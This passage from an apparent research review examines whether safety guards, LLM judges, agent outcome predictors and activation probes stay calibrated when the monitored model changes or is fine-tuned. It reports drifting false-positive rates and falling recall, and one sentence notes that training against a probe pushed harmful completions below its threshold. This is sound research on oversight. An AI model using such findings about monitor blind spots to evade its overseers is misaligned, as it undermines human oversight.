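So the guards were poorly calibrated before anyone changed a policy. Their ECE also varied widely between datasets. Llama Guard's was 0.090 on OpenAI's moderation prompts and 0.681 on the HarmBench prompts. HarmBench-Llama, a classifier built to judge whether attacks succeed, had an ECE of 0.151 on HarmBench responses and 0.525 on responses from another collection, WildGuardMix.

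Some of this comes from the make-up of the datasets. The HarmBench prompt set has 239 harmful prompts and SimpleSafetyTests has 100, and neither has any safe ones. If a guard is well calibrated on mixed traffic, about a fifth of the prompts to which it gives an unsafe probability of 0.8 will be safe. In these two sets none are safe, so the same guard would look underconfident. A guard that confidently labels harmful prompts safe gets a very high ECE on these sets, which is probably what happened to Llama Guard.

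Liu and colleagues conclude that guards tend to be overconfident, but the full set of reliability diagrams supports this for only six of the nine guards. On the WildGuardMix prompts, for example, most predictions by Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence above 90%, which was higher than their accuracy justified. The two Aegis guards and MD-Judge were not generally overconfident.

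If a guard's confidence is close to 1 on nearly every output, its ECE is close to its error rate. When such a guard is used on a new policy's outputs, its ECE therefore changes mainly with its error rate, and the exact values of its scores hardly matter.

The jailbreak set contains 602 prompts, generated with attack methods such as GCG and AutoDAN, and the responses to them. The six guards had an average ECE of 0.508 on the prompts (the published average of 0.540 leaves out WildGuard). The nine guards averaged 0.203 on the responses, about the same as on ordinary responses. Liu and colleagues suggest that attacks change the prompts more than the responses. That would be mildly reassuring for an operator whose guard reads responses, but the comparison varies the prompts, so it provides little evidence about the effect of changing the policy.

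On the jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had a high F1 score, 0.928, but also a high ECE, 0.349. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that are unsafe) and recall (the true-positive rate). A score of 0.928 means that at most 13.4% of the verdicts were wrong, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.134 of the ECE. If both figures rest on the same labels, the rest must be underconfidence, which means that WildGuard flagged many attacks with scores not far above 0.5. An operator using a threshold of 0.9 would then have missed attacks that count as caught in the F1 score.

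### One guard, ten response models

Liu and colleagues then grouped the jailbreak responses by the model that wrote them and dropped the smallest groups, leaving 540 responses from ten models. This is the closest they come to testing a change of policy, since each guard stays the same and only the exchanges differ. The table gives the size of each group and the ECE of four of the guards.

| Response model | Responses | Llama Guard | Aegis-Guard-Defensive | MD-Judge | WildGuard |
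|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 69 | 0.105 | 0.408 | 0.241 | 0.170 |
| Vicuna | 68 | 0.280 | 0.340 | 0.199 | 0.112 |
| Orca 2 | 65 | 0.264 | 0.339 | 0.167 | 0.201 |
| Baichuan 2 | 64 | 0.269 | 0.355 | 0.224 | 0.221 |
| Qwen | 62 | 0.230 | 0.271 | 0.144 | 0.092 |
| Koala | 59 | 0.274 | 0.313 | 0.262 | 0.373 |
| Solar | 45 | 0.494 | 0.222 | 0.193 | 0.155 |
| OpenChat | 38 | 0.403 | 0.309 | 0.255 | 0.254 |
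| Starling | 37 | 0.463 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.186 |
| Zephyr | 33 | 0.385 | 0.309 | 0.179 | 0.213 |

Llama Guard's ECE ranges from 0.105 on Llama 2's responses to 0.494 on Solar's. The other guards' ECE also varies, from 0.030 to 0.301 for HarmBench-Mistral and from 0.144 to 0.262 for MD-Judge, which varies the least.

Guards differ in which models' responses they are best calibrated on. Llama Guard has its lowest ECE on Llama 2 and its highest on Solar, while the reverse is true of Aegis-Guard-Defensive. It would explain this difference if Llama Guard mostly errs by passing unsafe responses and Aegis-Guard-Defensive, as its name suggests, by flagging safe ones. Llama Guard would then have few chances to be wrong on a model that refuses most attacks, and Aegis-Guard-Defensive would have many. Llama 2 is probably such a model, because eight of the nine guards had their lowest F1 on its responses,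 and F1 tends to be low when unsafe items are rare. Liu and colleagues do not give the share of unsafe responses for each model, so this explanation remains a guess.

If the guess is right, Llama Guard's low ECE on Llama 2's responses does not show that it detects harm well in them. Its F1 on those responses was only 0.444, and it would have been right mainly because most of them were safe. Fine-tuning that weakened Llama 2's refusals would then raise Llama Guard's ECE, even though the guard and its ability to detect harm had not changed.

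The samples are too small for minor differences in ECE to be meaningful, such as MD-Judge's 0.167 on Orca 2 and 0.199 on Vicuna. Zephyr's group has only 33 responses, which Liu and colleagues sorted into 15 bins, and a sample that small inflates the ECE of even a perfectly calibrated classifier. Three guards have an F1 of 0.945 on that group, which is possible only if each made three errors, yet their ECEs are about 0.20. Llama Guard's ECE range is too wide for sample size to be the whole explanation, because the standard error of an accuracy is at most 0.075 with 45 responses and 0.06 with 69.

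Pooling responses from several policies can hide differences in calibration between them. Aegis-Guard-Permissive had an ECE of 0.121 on responses in the whole jailbreak set, but at least 0.174 on each of the ten models' responses. Some of the gap must arise because small samples inflate ECE. The rest would arise because the guard is overconfident on one model's responses and underconfident on another's. Those errors cancel in the pooled set, but not for an operator who monitors only one policy.

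Liu and colleagues attribute the differences to training data. The Aegis guards were trained on responses from Mistral, and Llama Guard on responses from internal Llama checkpoints, while WildGuard and the two HarmBench classifiers were trained on responses from a wider range of models. The average ECE over the ten groups fits this explanation, at 0.317 for Llama Guard, 0.314 and 0.276 for the Aegis guards, and between 0.186 and 0.201 for the other three. The HarmBench classifiers had an advantage because their developers used this same dataset for validation, so WildGuard, with an average of 0.198, is better evidence for this explanation.

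Another weakness of the comparison is that its groups come from dividing up one dataset, so the prompts and attack methods may change along with the policy.

### How much of a response score depends on the prompt

A separate experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests one way a guard can go wrong when a policy changes. They took 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts, replaced every response with a single space, and had three versions of Llama Guard classify the responses. A blank response is harmless whatever the prompt.

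| Mean probability of "safe" for a blank response | After safe prompts | After unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.621 | 0.290 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.630 | 0.215 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.629 | 0.164 |

The guards were thus partly classifying the prompt, although they were instructed to classify the response, and the newest version did so most. Fine-tuning the policy changes its responses but not the prompts it receives. If a policy starts to comply with harmful requests it used to refuse, the true risk of those exchanges goes from near zero to near one. The part of the score that depends on the prompt doesn't change, so the score probably rises by less than the risk. The score would have been too high while the policy refused and might be too low once it complies.

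The experiment shows only that the prompt has a large influence on the guard when the response is blank. An explicit refusal contains text that the guard may recognise.

### Newer measurements on fixed text

Liu and colleagues tested guards from 2023 and 2024. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, July 2026) compared four guards with six general-purpose language models acting as moderators, on the same items from seven public datasets. Each dataset contributed about 200 items, roughly half of them harmful. The guards were Llama Guard 3, WildGuard, ShieldGemma and an Aegis guard, all from 2024, so the newer study does not cover newer guards.

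The guards had a mean ECE of 0.13 on datasets with no documented overlap with their training data, compared with 0.205 for the general-purpose models. They also raised fewer false alarms. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because its content policy covers only four kinds of harm. All of the items were fixed text, so the study does not vary the policy being monitored.

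It does allow a calculation of what a different policy might do. Hu reports ECE separately for harmful and benign items, though only for the general-purpose models. Llama-3.1-8B flags nearly everything. Its ECE was 0.030 on harmful items, where flagging is right, and 0.730 on benign ones. OLMo-2-7B passes most things, and its figures were 0.310 and 0.063. If the scores within each class stay the same and only the share of harmful items falls, those figures fix the new ECE within narrow limits:

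| | ECE with half the items harmful (measured) | ECE with 5% harmful (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.368 | about 0.69 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.127 | between 0.04 and 0.08 |

One moderator's calibration gets much worse and the other's improves, though neither gets better or worse at telling harmful items from benign ones. OLMo-2-7B would still miss 54% of the harmful items. Llama Guard and Aegis-Guard-Defensive show the same pattern, and here only the share of harmful items differs. An operator can't predict even whether ECE will rise or fall without knowing which kind of mistake the classifier makes.

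### Three policies and the same prompts

Huang and colleagues come closer to changing only the policy. They gave the same prompts, 1,000 from each of three safety datasets, to Qwen3-8B, Llama3-8B and Gemma2-9B. Various classifiers estimated the risk after only the first ten tokens of each response.

The reference value for each ten-token opening is the probability that its continuation is unsafe, rather than a yes or no. The same policy wrote 16 continuations of each opening, up to 512 tokens long, and a judge model decided which were unsafe. If 4 of the 16 were unsafe, the reference value was 0.25. The same opening can therefore have a different reference value under another policy.

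These are the ECEs on prompts from one of the datasets, PKU:

| Classifier | Qwen3-8B | Llama3-8B | Gemma2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.420 | 0.377 | 0.422 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.154 | 0.108 | 0.057 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.266 | 0.210 | 0.190 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.350 | 0.256 | 0.361 |
| XGuard | 0.353 | 0.290 | 0.206 |
| PolyGuard | 0.621 | 0.540 | 0.758 |
| Qwen3Guard-stream | 0.098 | 0.180 | 0.009 |
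| ProbGuard | 0.025 | 0.028 | 0.007 |

Five of these (the two Qwen3Guards, gpt-oss-safeguard, XGuard and PolyGuard) are newer than any dedicated guard that Liu and colleagues or Hu tested. Their high values should not count heavily against them, because most guards learned to judge finished text, and here they had to predict an ending from about the first ten words. The differences across a row are more informative, since the prompts and the task stay the same.

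A classifier's ECE sometimes differs greatly between policies. Qwen3Guard-stream, which is designed to monitor a response as the policy writes it, had an ECE of 0.009 on Gemma2-9B and 0.180 on Llama3-8B. Llama Guard 3's ECE was stable but poor, staying near 0.4 on every policy. PolyGuard's calibration got worse on Gemma2-9B, while that of several other classifiers improved. This would make sense if Gemma2-9B rarely wrote anything unsafe and PolyGuard often gave high scores, but Huang and colleagues do not report the share of unsafe continuations.

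ProbGuard, the paper's own classifier, reads the policy's token probabilities as well as the text. At each of the first ten steps it takes the 50 most likely next tokens with their probabilities, so it can use words that the policy might have written but didn't. It was the best calibrated in almost every comparison. On Llama3-8B with the SEval prompts, however, ShieldHead, a classifier that reads hidden states, had a slightly lower ECE (0.094 against 0.099), although the abstract reports that ProbGuard was best on all nine combinations of model and dataset.

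ProbGuard's ECE also depends on the policy. Averaged over the three datasets, it is 0.035 on Qwen3-8B, 0.058 on Llama3-8B and 0.018 on Gemma2-9B. In one comparison, the paper says that training used only Qwen3-8B. If that also holds for the main results, calibration was worse on Llama3-8B and better on Gemma2-9B than on the policy used in training.

A version of ProbGuard given only the written tokens did about as well on the PKU prompts, with ECEs of 0.018, 0.041 and 0.006. Most of the advantage over ordinary guards therefore seems to come from training on estimated probabilities, while information about unwritten tokens helps less consistently. This is encouraging for classifiers that read text. But unlike the other guards, ProbGuard was trained on verdicts from the judge model that also supplied the test's reference values, so any mistakes by that judge would count in ProbGuard's favour.

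### A judge that stayed frozen while a policy trained

Only Agnihotri and Kapoor's study here follows a single policy through training, and it tests mathematics, not safety. Besides the frozen judge that rewarded Qwen3-1.7B, they calibrated a second judge on the same answers from Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o-mini and Claude-3-Haiku, froze it, and used it as the reward in a separate run.

The judges were close relatives. Both used the same 27-billion-parameter language model and the same question. One took its probability from a special output layer trained for decisions in general. The other, which they call the softmax judge, compared the probabilities of the two option letters, much as a guard's score compares "safe" with "unsafe". For each judge they fitted two constants, a and b, and used

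r = σ(a × logit p + b)

as the calibrated probability, where p is the judge's original estimate.

| | Decision judge | Softmax judge |
|---|---|---|
| ECE on the calibration answers | 0.048 | 0.062 |
| ECE on the training policy's answers | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Brier score on the training policy's answers | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| AUROC on the training policy's answers | 0.956 | 0.943 |
| Mean score minus share correct, during training | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |

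The judges looked almost equally well calibrated on the calibration data, but on the new policy one judge's ECE grew by half and the other's more than doubled. An operator could not have predicted this difference from the first row. That row also slightly understates the calibration error, because it uses the same answers that were used to fit the constants. The judges also scored different answers during training, since each rewarded a separate copy of the policy and the copies drifted apart.

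Agnihotri and Kapoor do not report ECE at each step. Their figures of 0.074 and 0.141 each pool all 25,600 answers in a run. They do report the difference between the judge's mean score and the share of correct answers throughout training, and ECE is always at least the size of that difference. The softmax judge's ECE was therefore at least 0.09 at every stage. Errors that changed direction during training could still cancel out in the pooled figures.

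The mean difference also shows that switching to another model with a new set of problems did more damage than fine-tuning that model. Both judges started with a difference of zero, because fitting b by maximum likelihood makes the mean score equal to the share of correct answers on the calibration data. On Qwen3-1.7B and its training problems, their mean scores were off by at least 0.04 for one judge and 0.09 for the other from the beginning of training. The 100 steps of training then changed these errors by no more than 0.02 and 0.04, respectively.

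The adaptation was mild, though. The policy's accuracy on a standard test rose from 72.2% to 76.8% with the decision judge. A safety fine-tune that turned most refusals into compliance, or the reverse, would change the outputs far more.

The decision judge's other run, on problems that the policy mostly failed, is a rare case where an operating point was measured during training. The share of wrong answers that the judge accepted at a threshold of 0.5 stayed between 9% and 10% throughout the 50 steps, but its probabilities were clearly miscalibrated, with an ECE of 0.11. This is close to a real example of an operating point holding while calibration fails, although the share of correct answers that the judge accepted, 65% overall, was not tracked during training.

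The two judges also responded differently to new subjects. When Agnihotri and Kapoor applied the constants fitted on mathematics to the same four models' answers in four other areas, the decision judge's ECE fell in every area. The softmax judge's rose in every area, including from 0.199 to 0.300 on instruction-following tasks. An operator who calibrates a guard's two label tokens on one kind of traffic could likewise see calibration worsen when the prompts change, even if the policy stays the same.

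### A good average over ten agents

*Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) examines whether poor calibration transfer is spread across all policies or concentrated in a few. The classifier reads the text of a coding agent's actions so far and the feedback it has received, and predicts whether the agent will solve its task. One part predicts success and another predicts failure. When either part's predicted probability reaches 0.95, the system stops the agent to save money.

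Cao used 4,989 recorded runs by ten agents on the same 500 programming tasks. For each agent, Cao trained the predictor on the other nine agents' runs and used it unchanged to score that agent's runs. The measure is the mean score at the moment of stopping minus the share of predictions that came true. Unlike ECE, it covers only scores above the threshold, which are the ones an operator acts on.

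Across all agents, the predictions of success looked well calibrated, with a gap of 0.019. But for gpt-5-mini, only 78% of 235 predictions of success came true, and the gap was 0.186. Cao corrected for how often gpt-5-mini succeeds, using the log-odds formula for a change in prevalence and the agent's true success rate, which an operator would not know in advance. This reduced the gap only to 0.142, so most of the error had some other cause.

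Predictions of failure had a larger average gap, 0.106, which the correction lowered to 0.042. This drop is not strong evidence that differing success rates explain the problem, because nearly all of it comes from one agent. Gemini-3-pro succeeded in every one of its test runs, so all 25 confident predictions that it would fail were wrong. Based on Cao's counts, leaving this agent out also gives a gap of 0.042, without any correction. For Claude Opus 4.6, the correction lowered the gap from 0.111 to 0.105.

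When each agent has its own predictor, differences between agents could come from the agents or the predictors. Cao therefore also trained predictors on eight agents and applied them to the remaining two, repeating this for all 45 possible pairs. The median difference between two agents scored by the same predictor was 0.018 for success and 0.039 for failure, both below the 0.05 threshold Cao had set in advance for a broad problem. But the gaps for gpt-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6 remained, with medians of 0.138 over nine pairings and 0.111 over eight, respectively.

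These two cases are less certain than the number of repetitions suggests. Cao chose them from 20 combinations because their gaps were large, and each repetition changed the predictor's training data but scored the same agent's runs. The pattern also did not reappear on a second benchmark. There, the predictor was never confident enough to predict success for gpt-5-mini, and it made only 45 predictions of failure for Claude Opus 4.6, too few to tell whether there was a gap (0.062, with a 95% interval from −0.109 to 0.256).

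The study still shows the risk of relying on averages. A vendor could truthfully report that a classifier transfers well on average across ten policies, even if it is off by 14 percentage points on the one an operator is running.

### From different models to one fine-tuned model

None of these studies has every feature of the missing experiment:

| | Same classifier throughout | Same prompts for every policy | Follows one policy through training | Safety labels |
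|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Huang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, for predicted continuations |
| Agnihotri and Kapoor | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Cao | Only within each pair | Yes | No | No |

The comparisons between models do establish that a guard's ECE depends on the policy and the prompts as well as the guard. If a developer replaces the policy with one from another family, the old figure may no longer apply. The prompt-matched results of Huang and colleagues are the best evidence for this.

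Comparisons between model families are a weaker guide to fine-tuning. Models from different companies differ in pre-training data, size, style and refusal habits all at once, while a fine-tuned model inherits most of these from its parent. Ordinary fine-tuning should therefore shift a guard's calibration less than a change of model family does. The two mathematics judges behaved that way, but this evidence comes from one study with one small policy and light training.

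This expectation could easily fail if fine-tuning changes how often the policy complies with harmful requests. Even fine-tuning on harmless school mathematics can weaken a model's refusals. The fine-tuned model's compliance rate can then be closer to an unrelated model's than to that of the model it was tuned from. In that case, the wide range of Llama Guard's ECE across the ten response models is a fair indication of how much calibration could change. If the policy complies more often, a guard whose errors are mostly missed harm would look worse calibrated, and one whose errors are mostly false alarms would look better calibrated.

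Comparisons between existing models also leave out the effect of training against the guard. None of the ten response models was trained to get low scores from Llama Guard, so the error after such training could be larger than any measured across these models.

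## Do classifiers that read the policy's internal activations survive its fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning changes the policy's hidden states, so a probe that scores them can make new errors even on the same prompts. In most experiments so far, frozen probes still ranked unsafe prompts above safe ones, although one large study found that they became substantially worse at this. Their thresholds were less reliable, and in the worst case the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1% to 15%.

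Experiments on activation probes are better controlled than those on guard models because researchers can pass the same labelled prompts through the policy before and after an update, and score both sets of activations with the same probe.

### How an update moves a probe's score

Before the sigmoid, a linear probe's score is w·z + b, with w the probe's weights and z the rescaled hidden state. If an update changes z to z + d, the score changes by

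w·d = ‖w‖ × ‖d‖ × cos θ,

where ‖w‖ and ‖d‖ are the lengths of the two vectors and θ is the angle between them. A large displacement at right angles to w has no effect on the score, while a small one along w can have a large effect.

The displacement d differs from prompt to prompt, but if w·d is the same for every prompt, all scores shift by the same amount. If w·d rises steadily with the original score, the scores spread further apart. Neither change alters the order of the prompts, so AUROC stays the same. But if w·d varies for reasons unrelated to the original score, safe and unsafe prompts get mixed up in the ranking and AUROC falls. The hidden states may still separate safe from unsafe prompts along a different direction, which a new probe could find.

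In a hypothetical example, the scores of safe and unsafe prompts are normally distributed with means of 0 and 3, and both distributions have a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 gives a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Invented example | AUROC | False-positive rate | True-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.98 | 1.0% | 75% |
| All scores rise by 0.5 | 0.98 | 3.4% | 88% |
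| All scores rise by 1.3 | 0.98 | 15% | 98% |
| All scores multiplied by 1.5 | 0.98 | 6.0% | 93% |
| Unsafe mean falls from 3 to 1.5 | 0.86 | 1.0% | 20% |

The threshold sits in the thin tail of the safe scores, so an upward shift of half a standard deviation triples the false-positive rate, while a downward shift of the same size would cut it to 0.2%. In the last row, the false-positive rate is still exactly on target because the safe scores have not changed, although the probe now misses four in five unsafe prompts.

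The shift also miscalibrates the probabilities. With equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts, the calibrated probability that a prompt with score x is unsafe in this example is σ(3x − 4.5). Raising every score by 1.3 adds 3.9 to the log-odds, so a prompt that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe gets a 0.98 probability of being unsafe. When prevalence changes, by contrast, the scores stay the same but the correct log-odds change.

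### Eighteen comparisons on the same prompts

The 15% in the opening paragraph comes from Shire and Kim, who tested 16 updates between publicly released models of up to nine billion parameters. They tested two of the updates on two datasets. In each case they chose the probe's layer by AUROC on the old model. They say the probe "fails closed", blocking more than the operator intended, if its false-positive rate at least doubles, and "fails open" if the rate falls to half or less.

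All nine comparisons in the first phase start from a base model, which has only learned to continue text. In eight, the later model is the instruction-tuned version, and in one it is a newer base model. With a threshold set for 1% false positives, the probe failed closed in eight of the nine comparisons. The second phase covers new releases of instruction-tuned models and single post-training steps, such as preference optimisation. The probe failed closed in two of these comparisons and open in one.

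| Update | False-positive rate, as a multiple of the old rate | True-positive rate before → after | AUROC before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to instruct | 17.4 | 0.396 → 0.791 | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 0.413 → 0.681 | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base to instruct | 2.2 | 0.411 → 0.535 | 0.917 → 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | 1.6 | 0.371 → 0.427 | 0.909 → 0.913 |
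| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 0.420 → 0.570 | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to supervised fine-tune | 5.9 | 0.710 → 0.898 | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| OLMo-2-7B, supervised to preference-tuned | 1.05 | 0.829 → 0.837 | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Tulu-3-8B, supervised to preference-tuned | 0.78 | 0.825 → 0.778 | 0.987 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 0.738 → 0.365 | 0.978 → 0.973 |

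(The first five rows use prompts from a dataset called Aegis 2.0 and the others use WildGuardMix. The multiples are averages over 1,000 random divisions of the safe prompts into a part that sets the threshold and a part that tests it, which is why the first one is not exactly 15.12 divided by 1.01.)

In all ten comparisons where the probe failed closed, it also caught more harmful prompts. For Mistral the true-positive rate doubled, but if one prompt in 100 is harmful, the share of flagged prompts that are harmful would fall from 28% before the update to 5% afterwards. The extra false alarms probably also affect some users more than others. When Shire and Kim tried a probe at a middle layer of the Mistral model on 250 harmless prompts worded to resemble dangerous ones, it flagged 5% of them before the update and 48% afterwards.

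The last row of the table is more worrying for safety because the probe caught 37% of harmful prompts after a routine version change, down from 74%. An operator watching AUROC would have seen it fall by only 0.004. This is a single case, and the new version also changed how the model handles positions in the text, so we can't infer how often updates make a probe more permissive.

The count of ten failures depends somewhat on the definition. Shire and Kim fixed the twofold cutoff after seeing the first scores, and in four of the ten the range over the random divisions includes 2. The count also depends on the target rate. With thresholds set for 5% false positives, the probe failed closed in only five of the 18 comparisons and open in one. Some of this would be expected if the scores were normally distributed, because a shift of half a standard deviation multiplies a 1% rate by 3.4 but a 5%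 rate by only 2.5. Probes with one hidden layer did about as badly as linear ones, failing closed in seven of the nine first-phase comparisons.

The later post-training steps changed the false-positive rate little. In the four that followed supervised fine-tuning in OLMo-2 and Tulu-3, it stayed between 0.78 and 1.06 times its old value. The two phases also differed in how the models received the prompts, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the first step away from a base model is the dangerous one. Better support comes from a concurrent anonymous study that Shire and Kim describe, which followed probes across the checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B with a threshold set for 5% false positives. It too found that the ranking held while the threshold drifted, and that updates to an already post-trained model moved the threshold less than updates to the base model did. If this is right,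 an operator who fits a probe to a finished chat model and then fine-tunes that model lightly should expect less drift than the first phase suggests.

### A shift and a change of spread account for most of it

Shire and Kim asked how much of the change in the false-positive rate comes from the mean and standard deviation of the safe scores alone. Let μ₀ and σ₀ be these two numbers before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ afterwards. Their two-moment model replaces each old score x with

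x̃ = μ₁ + (x − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

and counts how many of the replaced scores reach the threshold T. Solving for x shows that this is the share of old scores at or above

μ₀ + (T − μ₁) × σ₀/σ₁.

The statistical model therefore represents the update as a change in the threshold, with the scores unchanged. It keeps the shape of the old score distribution, so it doesn't require the scores to be normally distributed.

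If the old scores are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the update raises the mean to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 1.2, the threshold of 2.33 is only 1.52 standard deviations above the new mean. The false-positive rate is then 6.4%, almost twice the 3.4% that the higher mean alone would cause.

A comparison counts as a success if the model's predicted change in the false-positive rate is within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change. For each update, the tests cover the layer that the deployed probe would use and several others.

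| Comparisons | Success with shift and spread | Success with shift alone |
|---|---|---|
| All 63 in the second phase | 90% | 73% |
| The 22 of these in which the rate changed by more than a factor of 1.5 | 77% | 41% |
| The 120 in the first phase in which the rate changed by that much | 86% | 27% |

The first row makes the model look better than it is, because in 41 of the 63 comparisons the rate hardly moved and a prediction of no change would have been correct. In the other rows the model still does well, and much better than a shift alone, so these updates do more than shift the scores.

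Shire and Kim recorded their second-phase predictions in a dated private record before any second-phase scores existed, so they could not have fitted the success criteria to those results. But the statistical model requires the new mean and standard deviation of the same prompts whose false-positive rate it gives, so it can explain a change after it has happened but cannot forecast one. It also describes only safe prompts, so it cannot show how much harm the classifier misses.

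### Safety data moved the threshold more than general data

Public releases differ in many ways at once, so Shire and Kim also fine-tuned one base model themselves, Mistral-7B v0.1. They used LoRA with the same settings each time, training on Alpaca, which contains general instructions, and on two safety datasets, HH-harmless and PKU-SafeRLHF. They measured the probe after 25, 100 and 400 training steps.

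| Training data | Steps | Mean displacement, length | Part along the probe's direction | Change in true-positive rate | False-positive rate at the worst layer (target 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 25 | 28.9 | −0.04 | +0.04 | 0.7–2.6% |
| Alpaca | 100 | 17.5 | −0.02 | +0.03 | 0.6–2.4% |
| Alpaca | 400 | 16.1 | −0.05 | +0.03 | 0.7–2.6% |
| HH-harmless | 25 | 59.0 | 3.5 | +0.38 | 29–39% |
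| HH-harmless | 100 | 27.2 | 1.3 | +0.22 | 9–15% |
| HH-harmless | 400 | 23.3 | 1.3 | +0.21 | 10–15% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 25 | 51.2 | 2.1 | +0.27 | 17–26% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 100 | 22.3 | 0.8 | +0.11 | 8–13% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 400 | 25.1 | 1.2 | +0.19 | 10–15% |

The lengths are in standard deviations of the hidden state's entries. The next column shows each length multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the displacement and the probe's direction, which is the part of the displacement that affects the probe's score.

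Safety data clearly moved the threshold more. After 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, the average hidden state of a safe prompt had moved less than twice as far as after 25 steps on Alpaca, but about fifty times as far along the probe's direction. Even so, the movement was almost entirely at right angles to the probe, with a cosine of 0.041, compared with an average of 0.012 for a random direction in 4,096 dimensions. Shire and Kim interpret this as safety training moving harmless prompts towards the probe's harmful side, but say they have not demonstrated the cause. One possible reason is that safety training requires the model to distinguish dangerous requests from safe ones on every prompt, which a base model has little need to do.

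Contrary to the prediction, more fine-tuning did not lead to larger errors. For all three collections, the average error over layers and the displacement were both largest after 25 steps. A developer who checks the probe only at the end of a long fine-tune could therefore miss an earlier checkpoint where its error was larger.

HH-harmless contains some of the test prompts, so PKU-SafeRLHF gives a more reliable comparison. Each row also comes from a single training run on one base model. The result is weak evidence about safety training for a model that already refuses harmful requests, which is the more common case for operators.

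Deliberately training a model against a probe shifts the probe's scores in the opposite direction. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), the frozen probe's scores fell for both harmful and benign completions until the average harmful completion scored below the threshold, although the two groups remained separable.

### A larger study found losses in ranking

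*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) reports more serious damage. The study covers two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and twelve updates. Some updates quantise the model, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. Others are LoRA fine-tunes on general instructions, refusals or the removal of personal information. A merged LoRA adds the trained matrices to the original weights, while QLoRA trains them on top of a quantised model.

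For each model, Duan trained probes on the last token of the prompt at six layers, with five random training samples per layer, and kept only probes with an initial AUROC of at least 0.75. This gave 2,520 probe-update pairs.

| Update | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation (three groups of methods) | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1–3% | 0% |
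| LoRA | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| Merged LoRA | −0.038 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

Quantisation does little harm, presumably because it is designed to preserve the function the model computes, which fine-tuning is not. LoRA and merged LoRA give nearly identical results, as expected, since merging changes how a server runs the model with almost no effect on what it computes.

The percentages are less precise than one would expect from 2,520 combinations. The 720 LoRA results come from three fine-tunes of each of two models, measured repeatedly at different layers and with slightly different probes. However, Duan trained the refusal fine-tune with three random seeds and found that the median change in AUROC varied by at most 0.024, so an unusual training run is unlikely to explain the results.

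The damage also depended heavily on what the probe detects. The next table pools all twelve updates, including quantisation.

| What the probe detects | Median AUROC before | Median change in AUROC | Fell by 0.05 or more | Median change in recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57% | −0.07 |
| Harmful prompts | 0.946 | −0.024 | 36% | −0.10 |
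| High-stakes situations (synthetic prompts) | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21% | −0.12 |
| Unsafe prompts among safe ones that resemble them | 0.993 | −0.005 | 8% | −0.03 |

Probes seem to degrade most when the fine-tuning data is close to their subject. In a smaller set of tests, the harmful-prompt probes degraded mainly under refusal training and stayed stable under the privacy fine-tune, which fits the LoRA series on Mistral. But the probes in the last row were the most stable, even though refusal training deals with exactly the distinction they make. They started with an AUROC of 0.993, so their two classes were probably far enough apart to stay separable after the activations shifted somewhat.

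The last column shows that recall at 1% false positives, the region where operators work, can fall more than AUROC does. This recall is a noisy measure because a typical test set held about 150 safe prompts, and 1% of that is one or two. It also assumes that the operator chooses a new threshold to fit the updated model, so it doesn't give the error rates at the old threshold. As Shire and Kim point out, Duan reports no false-positive rate for a frozen threshold.

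Duan also recorded the expected calibration error (ECE). The ECE of the original probes helps predict which of them will deteriorate, but Duan reports no ECE for any probe after an update. The largest study of frozen probes therefore doesn't show whether their probabilities stayed calibrated.

### Why one study sees the ranking fall and the other does not

Shire and Kim applied Duan's two failure criteria, a fall of at least 0.05 or a final AUROC below 0.70, to their 18 comparisons, and none of the probes failed. The median change in their LoRA series was about −0.009, compared with Duan's −0.037. They note that Bakker and Louizos found average falls of 5 to 10 percentage points for probes on LoRA-tuned Qwen2.5 models, so Duan's result is not isolated.

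The choice of layer probably explains part of the difference. Duan averages over six layers of varying quality, while the 18 comparisons use the layer with the best initial AUROC. Shire and Kim also saw larger losses at other layers, up to 0.11.

Another candidate is the token position the probe reads. Duan uses the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers, while Shire and Kim average over all tokens. Fine-tuning trains the model to answer differently, so the last position may well change more. *Represented but misread* (2026) offers some evidence from a different task, identifying the author of a text. Probes trained on base models worked almost as well on the post-trained versions when they read the tokens of the text. At the last position, even probes trained afresh on each version identified the author less well after post-training in four of six model families. When Shire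 and Kim repeated their second phase at the last position, one AUROC fell by 0.048, nearly enough to count as a failure by Duan's standard. However, the repeat also selected different layers.

Neither explanation is established. The models, the training data and the amount of training differ too, and Shire and Kim call the discrepancy unexplained.

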